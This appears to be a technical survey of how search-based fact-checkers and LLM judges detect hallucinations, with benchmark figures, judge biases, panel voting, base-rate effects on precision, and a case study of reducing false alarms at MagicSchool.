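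More recent checks let a model decide when to search. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact skips the search for claims the model is confident about, and reads longer chunks of documents because snippets often don't contain enough evidence. Zheng and colleagues' verifier, EAVer, groups claims about the same person or event and searches only if it is unsure about one of them. It writes short notes on what it finds and reuses them for related claims, so it needs about 3 searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE. *SAGE* (Badshah, 2026) describes a judge that summarizes each round of results and uses the summary to write better queries. The judge reached "substantial to perfect" agreement with human evaluations on several question-answering benchmarks.

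Zheng and colleagues compared several of these methods with human labels on the benchmark FaStFact-Bench. Macro-F1 in the table is the average of two scores, one for finding supported claims and one for finding unsupported ones, each of which combines precision and recall.

| Checker | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 60.9 | 50% |
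| VeriFastScore | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer (8-billion-parameter model) | 74.1 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 70.7 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 72.2 | 42% |

Two judges that never searched had higher Macro-F1 scores than the four older methods, although SAFE was built on GPT-4.1 in this test. The benchmark scores only claims that match one on the human annotators' list, and the older methods split answers so finely that many of their claims had no match. The methods were therefore scored on different sets of claims, so the comparison doesn't show that searching makes a judge worse. Even the best search-based checkers, however, accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

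### An audit of labels made by web search

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used a web-search check to produce training data for probes. The team gave each answer to Claude 4 Sonnet with a search tool and told it to copy out every name, date, number and citation, search for evidence, and label each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They counted items with either of the last two labels as hallucinations. Because the checker occasionally hallucinated items itself, they discarded any that did not appear word for word in the answer. In their example of this error, the checker flags the size of an investment by Accel Partners in an answer that never mentions the firm.

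A person then searched the web for 50 of the labeled items without seeing the labels, and agreed with 84% of the labels. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. This test can't reveal errors that the checker never extracted, so the team also had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages as conversation and insert wrong dates, quotations and figures. Across 100 passages, the checker found 729 of the 904 inserted errors (80.6%). It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the items it extracted from unchanged text.

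The checker correctly labeled every planted error it extracted, so all 175 misses were errors it had not extracted, and better search results would not have caught any of them. The false flags may come partly from the labeling rule, because the prompt tells the model to choose "Insufficient Information" when in doubt and the team counts that label as a hallucination. Obeso and colleagues expect real answers to be harder to check than text based on Wikipedia, so these figures may be optimistic.

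### How a search can mislead the check

**The check treats claims without evidence as false.** One claim checked in Song and colleagues' study was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the era, so the check marked the claim unsupported. The researchers searched extensively themselves and found nothing for or against it.

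Search results often leave a claim undecided. When people labeled 320 claims from the study using search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 undecided. A check that merges contradicted and undecided claims would mark 144 as unsupported, although only 9 of those would have evidence against them. Reading more results has limited value, since the first result helped to settle a claim 36% of the time and the last one only 13%.

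A fact's absence from a page is some evidence against it if the page would normally mention it. Min and colleagues treated the claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* as an error because her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her. But their annotators also rejected a true claim, that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, because the newspaper's page mentioned this and his didn't.

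**The results are about someone else with the same name.** Suppose an answer claims that an architect called David Chen won an award in 2015, and the top search result is about a chemist of the same name who won one that year. A check that matches only the name, the year and the word "award" will accept the claim. If the chemist's award was in 2012, the check may report a contradiction that doesn't exist. Amatya and colleagues told their human annotators to treat a page about a namesake as no evidence either way. An automatic check can do the same only if the claim identifies the person, so the extraction step should keep the word "architect". *NewsBench* (2026), which tests AI answers about the news, discards claims that are too vague to verify independently.

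**Search results can be outdated or contradict each other.** If the headphone store has just changed its return window, the verdict depends on whether the search finds the store's page or a shopping blog that still lists the old policy. Rajendhran and colleagues report that searches sometimes returned both supporting and contradicting passages for a claim, which could flip its label.

Sometimes the pages only seem to conflict. When EAVer checks the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922, it may find pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and a model can easily confuse the two years. Zheng and colleagues think such half-familiar claims lead to broad queries that don't settle the question. EAVer was right about 67% of the claims it had marked as medium confidence, but about 80% of those it had marked as low confidence. *FactReasoner* (2025) handles conflicts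 more explicitly by building a probabilistic model of the logical relations between claims and passages. It uses this model to assess each claim instead of asking a language model for separate verdicts.

**Several pages can repeat the same error.** PerplexityAI wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala "various debutant director awards". Wikipedia had a similar sentence, but the news article cited there did not support the claim, and a table in Wikipedia showed a single award. A check that retrieved the sentence would have accepted the claim, even though PerplexityAI may have copied it from that sentence. Finding more pages helps only if their authors did their own research instead of copying from Wikipedia.

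**Some facts are too recent or too private to be on the web.** A claim about headphones that went on sale this morning may be true before any search engine has indexed a page about them. In *NewsBench*, raters take into account the date the model wrote its answer, so they can judge a claim by what was known at the time. Waiting for pages to be indexed does not help with private claims such as "My grandpa assembled a TV".

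Whether a check should flag private claims depends on where the generator could have got them. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) asks models who recorded a clip of shattering glass and with which microphone, details nobody could work out from the clip. Its judge searches the web if the clip's description lacks the evidence. It counts an unsupported name as a hallucination but accepts an admission that the answer is unknown, which is fair because the model had no way of knowing. The same rule would be wrong for a chatbot that repeats what a user has just told it about her grandfather. The conversation is the source in that case, so a groundedness check would suit the claim better than a search.

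### Separating retrieval errors from judging errors

When one of these checks gives a wrong verdict, the search may have missed the evidence or the judge may have misread it. Changing only the evidence, while keeping the claims and the judge the same, is one way to tell these apart. Amatya and colleagues did this with biographies, replacing web results with passages from the person's own article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. The factual precision of the untrained model fell from 35% to 14%, and 27% of the verdicts on its claims changed. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. The models' ranking changed too, so the source can affect both the scores and which model looks most factual.

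*FactAlign* (2024) reports very little effect from replacing Google with a Wikipedia retriever in a check modeled on SAFE, which seems to contradict this. The numbers of supported and unsupported claims per answer had correlations of 0.93 and 0.82 with SAFE's. But a correlation can stay high even if every answer loses a similar share of its supported claims, so these figures don't rule out a large drop in precision. Amatya and colleagues also searched only one article per person, a much narrower source than *FactAlign*'s.

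The wording of the queries also affects accuracy. Rajendhran and colleagues trained their model on evidence from searches for individual claims. When they gave it evidence from searches for whole sentences instead, its accuracy on claims dropped by about 20%. Only 17% of the pages found by the claim searches also appeared in the sentence searches. Further training on a mixture of the two kinds of evidence reduced the drop.

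To isolate judging errors, researchers can instead give people the same evidence as the judge. Two members of Amatya's team labeled 300 claims this way, using only the search results. Where they agreed, the automatic check was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. In the other 35% of rejections, both people thought the results supported the claim, so the error came from the judge, not the search. The 97% reflects only whether the search results supported the claims, so a false claim backed by a bad page would count as a correct acceptance. That may be one reason the check looks so cautious here. It uses the VeriScore method, which accepted half of the unsupported claims on FaStFact-Bench.

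Zheng and colleagues tried to correct judging errors without changing the search. They collected 794 cases in which their verifier had found enough evidence but still given at least one wrong verdict, and trained it to prefer a copy of its own work with only the verdicts corrected. About half the cases involved wrong acceptances and half wrong rejections, so the verifier could not improve just by rejecting more claims. In the version that improved most, the share of unsupported claims wrongly accepted fell from 38.5% to 34.2%. VeriScore, another automatic checker, produced the labels for that test, so some of the remaining errors may be disagreements between the two checkers.

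## How often judge models are wrong, and in what ways

In one 2026 study, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B agreed with human reviewers almost as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. In another, it agreed with human labels only a little better than chance, but it had to answer a harder question about a more difficult set of answers. In this section, a hallucination is a statement that the supplied source does not support, unless a study compares the answer with something other than that source.

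### Three judges and 916 flagged answers

In the second study, the repair experiment, Mulakkayala and colleagues at Leiden University used models in two roles. A verifier scored individual claims to decide which ones needed repair. Three judges read each whole answer, before and after the repair, and copied out any text that the source did not support. If a judge copied out any text, the answer counted as hallucinated.

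The verifier, Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 32B, flagged every claim with a support score below 0.50. The team could match 6,921 claims to RAGTruth's human annotations.

| | Annotators marked a fault | Annotators marked nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier flags | 1,035 | 1,549 | 2,584 |
| Verifier passes | 171 | 4,166 | 4,337 |
| Total | 1,206 | 5,715 | 6,921 |

The verifier's recall was 0.858, but its precision was only 0.401, so by the annotators' labels about three in five of its flags were wrong. Precision was low despite a good AUROC of 0.881 because there were almost five times as many good claims as bad ones. The verifier flagged 27% of the good claims, which was more claims than the errors it caught. Claims were matched to annotations only approximately, so the exact precision is uncertain.

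The scores also depended on the type of answer. The median support score was 0.97 for claims in summaries and 0.56 for claims in answers to questions, so the same threshold sent 34% of the summary claims to repair and 50% of the claims in answers to questions. A company that chooses its threshold using one type of answer should expect it to flag a different share of claims in another type.

The three judges were Qwen 2.5 32B again, Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemma 2 27B, all with the same prompt. The next table gives the share of the 916 answers that each judge marked as hallucinated.

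| Judge | Original | After deletion | After replacement | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, with deletion first and rewriting last, but their estimates of how much the repairs helped differed widely. Deletion cut the hallucination rate by 39.2 points according to Qwen and 4.3 points according to Gemma, a ninefold difference. The ratio was even larger for rewriting, at 28.4 points to 1.5. A team could therefore have used any of the judges to choose the repair with the lowest hallucination rate, but its report of how many answers were still faulty after deletion would have been either 54% or 95%, depending on the judge.

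Qwen's large drop may be partly an artifact. Qwen had also selected the claims to delete, so the repaired answers no longer contained the ones it had flagged. Mulakkayala and colleagues added the other two judges for this reason.

Compared with the annotators' labels on the original answers, the judges caught nearly every hallucinated answer and wrongly flagged most of the clean ones:

| Judge | Kappa with the labels | Hallucinated answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
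|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.317 | 98% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.203 | 94% | 21.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.029 | Over 99% | 2.3% |

Gemma's verdicts matched the annotators' labels on 81% of answers. A program that flagged every answer would have matched just as many, because the annotators labelled 81% of the answers as hallucinated. Gemma passed 4 of the 176 answers they labelled as clean.

These 176 clean answers were not typical, because they were all false alarms from an earlier detector, a Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth. The team had run the detector over 2,700 answers and given the judges only the 916 it flagged, which excluded another 1,581 clean answers. It isn't surprising, then, that the three judges also flagged many of the 176. Some of them probably did contain errors that the annotators had missed.

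Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, ran a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge on unfiltered answers from the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which gives an idea of how much this selection matters. The judge's precision was 0.482, its recall 0.856 and its accuracy 0.806. These figures imply that it passed about 80% of the clean answers, far more than any of the Leiden judges did. The model and prompt also differed, so selection may not explain the whole gap. Even on unselected answers, slightly more than half of the judge's flags were wrong according to the labels.

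### The same model on a narrower question

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, used Llama 3.1 70B to judge citations in long reports. Two smaller Llama models wrote the reports from up to 15 documents, with one citation per sentence, and the judge labelled whether the cited document supported the sentence. Two people independently assessed 100 of these judgments. Their kappa (agreement corrected for chance) with each other was 0.71, and the judge's mean kappa with them was 0.68. Changing the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, altered fewer than 1.5% of the labels.

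In the Leiden experiment, the same model had a kappa of 0.20. One likely reason for the difference is that it had to judge whole answers, which averaged between eight and nine claims, and a single objection was enough to fail an answer. If a judge wrongly objected to 15% of supported claims, and its errors were independent, it would pass only 23% of answers with nine supported claims, which is close to the pass rates of Qwen and Llama.

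The wording of the task may also matter. The Leiden judges had to search an answer for unsupported text, and a model with those instructions may tend to find some. The citation judge answered a yes-or-no question about one sentence. *FACTUM*'s sample was also random, while the Leiden answers had all failed an earlier check. A hundred judgments is a small sample, so the true kappa could be noticeably higher or lower than 0.68, but it is unlikely to be as low as 0.20.

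Some judging tasks are even easier. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, and used a judge to identify hallucinated answers. The judge received the question, the model's answer and the correct answer, and two thirds of the questions were yes-or-no. If the correct answer is "no" and the model wrote "Yes, there is a dog", the judge doesn't need to see the image and has little room to disagree with a person. Good results on this task are very weak evidence of how the same judge would do with a ten-page contract and no answer key.

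Hallucinations are harder to detect when the source text is long. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TRIVIA+, whose longest source text has 94,000 characters. Their judge's F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.71 on sources under 1,000 characters, 0.72 on those from 1,000 to 5,000, and 0.62 on longer ones. The other five detectors they tested also did worst on the longest sources.

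Judges can also be too lenient. AICET, a research center at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models validate feedback written by other models. Its paper *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that the judges recognized valid feedback more than 96% of the time but were much worse at catching invalid feedback, and the team calls them too agreeable. Many of the tasks had more than one correct answer. A judge may accept whatever sounds reasonable when it has no fixed text to compare against, and may object to ordinary paraphrase when it is told to look for unsupported text. A company therefore needs to test its own setup before assuming that its judge is too strict, as the Leiden judges were, and correcting for it.

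### When the label is wrong and the judge is right

All of these error rates treat the human labels as correct. If annotators overlooked real errors, some of the judges' "false alarms" were correct detections. One example is the RAGTruth answer described earlier, which gave the number of sick passengers as 100 instead of 95.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, tested this possibility on two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each summary contained anything the article didn't support. Each model had to give a reason and quote any unsupported words. Two human reviewers then checked summaries on which the two models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

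When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 in SummEval (87%). When only one model disagreed with the label, the reviewers agreed with Gemini in 26 of 35 cases and with GPT-5 Mini in 4 of 22. Across all 141 cases, the reviewers overturned the original label 100 times.

The direction of the dispute made a large difference:

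| Dispute | Cases | Reviewers overturned the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label says clean, one or both models say hallucinated | 78 | 72 (92%) |
| Label says hallucinated, one or both models say clean | 63 | 28 (44%) |

The first row covers the kind of dispute that made the Leiden judges look so inaccurate. If the same proportion applied to the Leiden results, most of those judges' supposed false alarms would be real hallucinations.

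I would not carry the 92% over, and the study itself gives several reasons for caution.

The reviewers were two members of the team who had not done this kind of work before. They saw each model's reason and quoted words before they decided, and a specific objection is easy to agree with. If the two could not settle a case, the team took a majority vote of five labels, two of which came from the models. Nobody reviewed the summaries where both models agreed with the original label, so any shared errors stayed in the data.

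Correcting the labels also improved the models' scores less than one might expect from the 92%. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86% to 90% on QAGS-C and from 89% to about 91% on SummEval. Gemini's rose from 88% to 96% on QAGS-C and from 87% to about 91% on SummEval. In the Leiden experiment, missed annotations could explain a good part of Qwen's and Llama's false alarms. They are a much less convincing explanation for Gemma's, because almost every one of the 176 answers labelled clean would have to contain an error.

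Chen and colleagues found that, after two rounds of training, their 18 annotators were right about 77% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. The team therefore collected several labels for each sentence, up to six in the first round of labelling, and removed the weakest annotators before the second. Against these labels, the Claude judge had a recall of 0.821 and a precision of 0.601, meaning that about two in five of its flags were wrong. Precision on RAGTruth was lower, at 0.482. Better labels may explain some of the difference, but TRIVIA+ also contains more hallucinations, which raises precision by itself.

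Having models correct the labels creates a different problem, because it inflates the scores of judges that make the same errors as those models. Chen and colleagues used their judge's verdicts as the test labels, then scored a version of the same judge with three examples added to its prompt. It scored 93% accuracy against those labels but 74% against the human labels.

### Biases that change a verdict

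Much of the research on judge models is about picking the better of two answers. Some of the biases found in that task have no effect when a judge instead checks a single answer against a source.

Order bias means that the verdict depends on which answer comes first. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found very little of it, with scores of at most 0.04, where 0 means no preference. A check on a single answer can't have this bias, though the order of the retrieved passages could still affect the verdict.

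**Length bias** is a preference for longer or shorter answers regardless of content. Three of Soumik's judges (Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash) preferred longer answers, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral. In a groundedness check, length matters mainly because a longer answer gives the judge more claims to misjudge.

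Formatting had the largest effect in that study. Scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favor of answers with headings, bullets and bold type over plain prose. A judge that checks claim by claim is less exposed to this effect than one that reads the whole answer, because splitting the answer into plain claims first removes nearly all the formatting.

**Preference for related models** can affect both tasks. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine judges' scores on more than 5,000 examples with expert human ratings, to separate favoritism from real differences in quality. It found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own outputs and to those of other models from the same family. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the preference and sometimes increased it.

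These results concern scores for general quality. A supplied source should limit favoritism, because the judge can check a claimed 30-day return window against the returns page no matter which model wrote the claim. Close calls about paraphrase and inference leave more room for favoritism. The risk is probably greatest when the judge has no source, because it may have learned the same false date as the generator.

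**Prompt wording** matters a great deal in groundedness checks. Chen and colleagues gave the same Claude model three prompts and the same RAGTruth questions:

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 0.482 | 0.856 | 81% |
| With three examples added | 0.490 | 0.875 | 81% |
| Rewritten by an automatic prompt improver | 0.373 | 0.963 | 70% |

The prompt meant to improve the judge made it stricter. It caught more hallucinations but also raised many more false alarms, much as a more sensitive threshold would have. A team that changes its prompt should therefore measure both missed hallucinations and false alarms again.

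Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, combined 37 models with five types of judge prompt and found that the best type depended heavily on the model. They dropped seven models early on because these did not reliably return a verdict in the requested format. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out a closing bracket, so they adjusted their software to handle this. In a live system, the developer has to decide in advance how to treat an unreadable verdict, because counting it as a pass would let an unchecked answer through.

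**Change between runs** means that a judge gives different verdicts on the same answer. *Rating Roulette* (2025) defines self-reliability as a judge's agreement with itself over several runs with the same prompt and settings. Results vary widely. The citation judge in *FACTUM* hardly changed, but Scale, which sells data and evaluation services, reports in *Smoothing out LLM variance* that metrics from an identical test moved by as much as 10% to 15% from one day to the next. Scale was comparing pairs of AI agents, a more open-ended task than checking a citation. In a groundedness check, verdicts are most likely to flip on claims near the threshold, such as "The refund takes about a week".

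A judge can also keep returning the same verdict while its explanation changes. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found this when testing judges on whether a model had followed its instructions. The explanations were stable more than 90% of the time when the task was to extract specific items, such as names. Unstable explanations matter if an employee uses them to decide what to fix. The paper recommends using ordinary code instead of a judge for anything code can verify.

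| Bias | Comparing two answers | Checking one answer against a source |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Can decide a close comparison | Does not arise |
| Length | Can favor the longer or shorter answer | More claims, so more chances of a false alarm |
| Formatting | Often strong | Mostly disappears if the check splits the answer into claims |
| Related models | Can favor the judge's own family | Can excuse errors, mainly in close calls |
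| Prompt wording | Can change which answer wins | Shifts the balance between misses and false alarms |
| Change between runs | Can reverse a close comparison | Mostly affects claims near the threshold |

Text written to influence a judge can also change its verdict.

### Panels of judges from different developers

If a judge favors models from its own developer, adding judges from other developers reduces the effect. FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark that tests whether answers stick to a long supplied document, originally averaged scores from judges by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the Google judge gave Google's models six extra points and the other two were neutral, the average would rise by only two. Chen and colleagues point out that FACTS does not release the answers it scored, so outsiders can't easily check how well the panel does.

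A panel can also correct random mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 20% of answers, independently of each other. A majority vote is wrong only if at least two of them are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The panel's error rate is about 10%, half that of a single judge. But if two of the three judges always give the same verdict, they decide every vote, and the error rate goes back to 20%. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

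Voting reduces errors that judges make separately, but judges from different developers can still make the same mistakes. The three Leiden judges were all too strict. Of the 176 clean answers, Alibaba's Qwen passed 45, Meta's Llama 38 and Google's Gemma 4. A majority vote could have passed at most 42, fewer than Qwen alone, because any two of the judges include Llama or Gemma.

DataRobot's *Judging judges* also found no accuracy advantage in practice from using a panel of judge models. The company, which sells software for building AI systems, took the majority verdict of three or five open models from developers including Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek, Google and NVIDIA. Panels could still help in other settings, but a company should compare the panel with its best single judge before paying for the extra calls.

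Some human labels may be worth more than extra judges. A team can use them to estimate how often its judge passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones, then correct the overall pass rate:

true share of good answers = (share passed − pass rate for bad answers) / (pass rate for good answers − pass rate for bad answers)

An agreeable judge might pass 96% of good answers and 70% of bad ones (invented numbers). If it passes 83% of a chatbot's answers, the true share of good answers is (0.83 − 0.70) / (0.96 − 0.70), or 50%. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a regression method that models each judge's two rates in this way. With five human-labeled datasets for calibration, the method's largest error in estimating a model's quality was 1.2%, half that of the best panel of 14 models. The correction estimates how many answers are bad but doesn't identify which ones, so it is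 useful for monitoring but not for inline checks.

### Auditing a judge before relying on it

In October 2026 Google published a three-part method for auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. A team first tests stability by giving the judge the same output several times and measuring how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the scoring instructions are ambiguous. The team then compares the judge with human experts, using kappa or a similar measure, because plain agreement can make a lenient judge look better than it is.

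The third part is to use more than one judge. Each judge can score a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the accuracy score. At least two different models can also judge the same output, and growing disagreement between them can reveal a problem before anyone reviews the answers by hand.

The Leiden results show what each part can catch. Those judges ran at a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose its most likely word every time, so Gemma would probably have passed a stability test while flagging almost everything. The second part would have revealed the problem, because Gemma's kappa was 0.029. The third part would also have indicated a problem, because the judges' kappas with each other ranged from 0.072 to 0.481. That comparison needs no human labels, but it can't identify which judge is wrong, and it would have missed the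 strictness that all three shared.

The second part therefore matters most, and it depends on the test set. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, another Google guide, suggests including both passes and failures of varying difficulty, such as 10 good outputs and 20 bad ones. That is enough to find a judge as extreme as Gemma, but 10 good outputs are too few to measure a false alarm rate, since a judge that passes 8 of them could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organization RAND for testing judges more systematically.

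The good examples should include difficult ones, such as fair paraphrases and claims that combine two passages, because a strict judge wrongly rejects these. The labels need care too, because one annotator as accurate as those Chen and colleagues trained would mislabel nearly a quarter of the items in a test set, and even a perfect judge would then appear only 77% accurate.

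## Why most flags can be false alarms when errors are rare

A test set of 10 good outputs and 20 bad ones, like the one Google's guide suggests, contains a much larger share of errors than most chatbots produce in use. Because precision drops as errors become rarer, a verifier can look precise on such a test set and then raise mostly false alarms in use. In this section, a hallucination is a claim the supplied source does not support, unless a study uses another standard.

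### From error rates to precision

Take a large batch of claims with a base rate of b. If the check has a recall of r, its correct flags make up br of all the claims. The other 1 − b of the claims are good, and a check with a false alarm rate of f wrongly flags (1 − b)f of the total. Precision is therefore:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

The verifier in the Leiden repair experiment had a recall of 0.858 and a false alarm rate of 0.271. Mulakkayala and colleagues measured these rates on answers that a detector had already flagged, so they are only an illustration here. In that data, 17.4% of claims were hallucinated, which gives the 40% precision reported earlier when entered in the formula. If 2% of claims were hallucinated, the verifier would flag 172 of the 200 hallucinated claims in a batch of 10,000 and 2,656 of the 9,800 good ones, so its precision would be about 6%. On a test set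 with twice as many hallucinated claims as good ones, its precision would be 86%.

The next table keeps recall at 0.858 and varies the other two rates.

| Base rate | Precision if f = 27.1% | Precision if f = 5% | Precision if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.4% | 40% | 78% | 95% |
| 5% | 14% | 47% | 82% |
| 2% | 6% | 26% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 8% |

Better recall would barely improve precision. At a base rate of 2%, a verifier that caught every hallucination but kept its false alarm rate of 27.1% would have a precision of 7%. Pinterest has the same problem when it uses a language model to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1% of views involve a violation, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half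 of the flags wrong. They therefore tune their prompts mainly to reduce false alarms.

Showing that a false alarm rate is that low takes many error-free examples. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a judge that reviews the steps an AI agent takes, and the judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. Its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, the judge's precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

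*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) shows how this can happen even with a fairly low false alarm rate. In the study, GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages from European guidelines. Over three runs with four retrieval set-ups, the smaller model accepted 14,274 claims and flagged 606 as contradicting the guidelines. The team audited every flag by hand, and a doctor confirmed the ones that looked like real errors. Only 284 flags (47%) were right. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guideline, and in the other 87 it matched another source or a different version of the guideline. The verifier wrongly flagged only about 2% of good claims, but there were so many good claims that false alarms made up more than half of its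 flags.

False alarms waste reviewers' time, and they can also make correct claims wrong when a system rewrites whatever it flags. The Leiden system needlessly edited most of the clean answers it received. The cardiology system also rewrote whatever it flagged, and of 75 distinct claims that it had flagged although they agreed with the guideline, 15 ended up as errors.

### How MagicSchool reduced its false alarms

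MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had so many false alarms that its analysts could not find the real problems among them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges that monitor the company's products for student safety, tone, teaching value and structure. Only two of the judges check for false or ungrounded claims, and together they raised just one flag after the changes described below.

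Over six months the judges flagged about 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those flags. Some false alarms came after a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge. The pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day, although the answers had not become worse.

The team made three changes. It ran many of the judges repeatedly on each answer, up to five times, and flagged the answer only if it failed every run. It chose a judge model separately for each check. It also made the rubrics, the written instructions that define a failure, more lenient. Under the old flattery rubric, for example, a response could fail for three phrases of excessive praise close together. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must also crowd out the teaching.

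In the team's test on 2,482 synthetic cases designed to be difficult, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. Precision per flag therefore rose from 0.6% to 49%.

The improvement is large, but precision would probably be lower than 49% for other kinds of check. The team tuned its judges on these same cases. It also reviewed all the later flags by hand but dismissed some of the earlier ones using fixed rules, so the two precision figures are not strictly comparable. Most importantly, 30 of the 43 correct flags came from two judges that look for malformed or cut-off responses, which are easy to recognize. Those two judges made no false alarms, while the other 19 judges were right in only 13 of 58 flags, or 22%.

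Rohlfs and colleagues did not test each change separately, but their records suggest that the rubrics mattered most. The readability judge still runs only once per answer, yet it went from flagging 11.3% of cases to none.

### What the planted failures can show

Changing a judge to raise fewer false alarms can also make it miss more real failures. To check for this, the MagicSchool team wrote 570 responses with egregious failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge. In one, a student mentions self-harm in an essay and the AI comments only on the writing. The final judges caught all 570, while the original versions had caught between 73% and 100%, depending on the judge.

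This is good evidence that the softer judges still recognize blatant failures. But with only 12 cases, a perfect score is compatible with a true capture rate as low as 73.5%. The score is also partly a result of selection, because the team had rejected any version of the most important judges that missed one of these cases.

The test provides almost no evidence about subtler errors, because the team kept a case only if human reviewers and several judge models agreed that it was a clear failure. A softer rubric, or a rule that every run must fail, is most likely to turn a correct flag into a pass in borderline cases, which the team dropped.

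Subtle errors may be the most common kind in factual checks. Of the 59 distinct hallucinations that the cardiology verifier caught, 39 had a wrong numerical threshold or a recommendation of the wrong strength. One error it missed was a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. Under six of MagicSchool's new rubrics, a response fails only if the failure dominates it, which would let through an answer with one wrong number. The team did not apply that rule to its two factual checks, but it changed both to judge the response as a whole instead of failing it for a single listed item. The planted failures can't show how many isolated false statements that change lets through.

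Reviewing accepted claims is one way to estimate how many errors a checker misses. Masimov and colleagues had the doctor assess 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, and five were wrong. The sample deliberately included extra claims that a second judge had disputed. After correcting for this, the team estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. That amounts to about 450 missed errors, compared with 284 caught, so recall, the share of errors caught, was roughly 39%. The true recall could be anywhere from about 23% to 75%.

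### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

If repeated runs were independent, a rule that every run must fail would be very effective. With three runs, the chance that all three flag a good claim is f³, and the chance that all three flag a hallucinated one is r³. For the Leiden verifier:

f³ = 0.271³ ≈ 0.020

r³ = 0.858³ ≈ 0.632

If 2% of 10,000 claims were hallucinated, the panel would flag 126 of the 200 hallucinated claims and 195 of the 9,800 good ones. Precision would rise from 6% to about 39%, and recall would fall from 86% to 63%. Five runs would raise precision to 87% but catch fewer than half of the hallucinations.

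In practice the runs are far from independent, because the same model reads the same text with the same instructions each time. If it mistakes a fair paraphrase for an unsupported claim once, it will probably do so again. Suppose that, because of such mistakes, the Leiden verifier flags 20% of good claims on every run, and flags each of the other good claims with a probability of 8.9% per run. Its false alarm rate on a single run is then about 27.1%. Requiring three runs to agree removes nearly all the random false alarms but none of the consistent ones, so the rate falls only to about 20%. At a base rate of 2%, the panel's precision would be about 8% even if it lost no recall, compared with 39% if the runs were independent.

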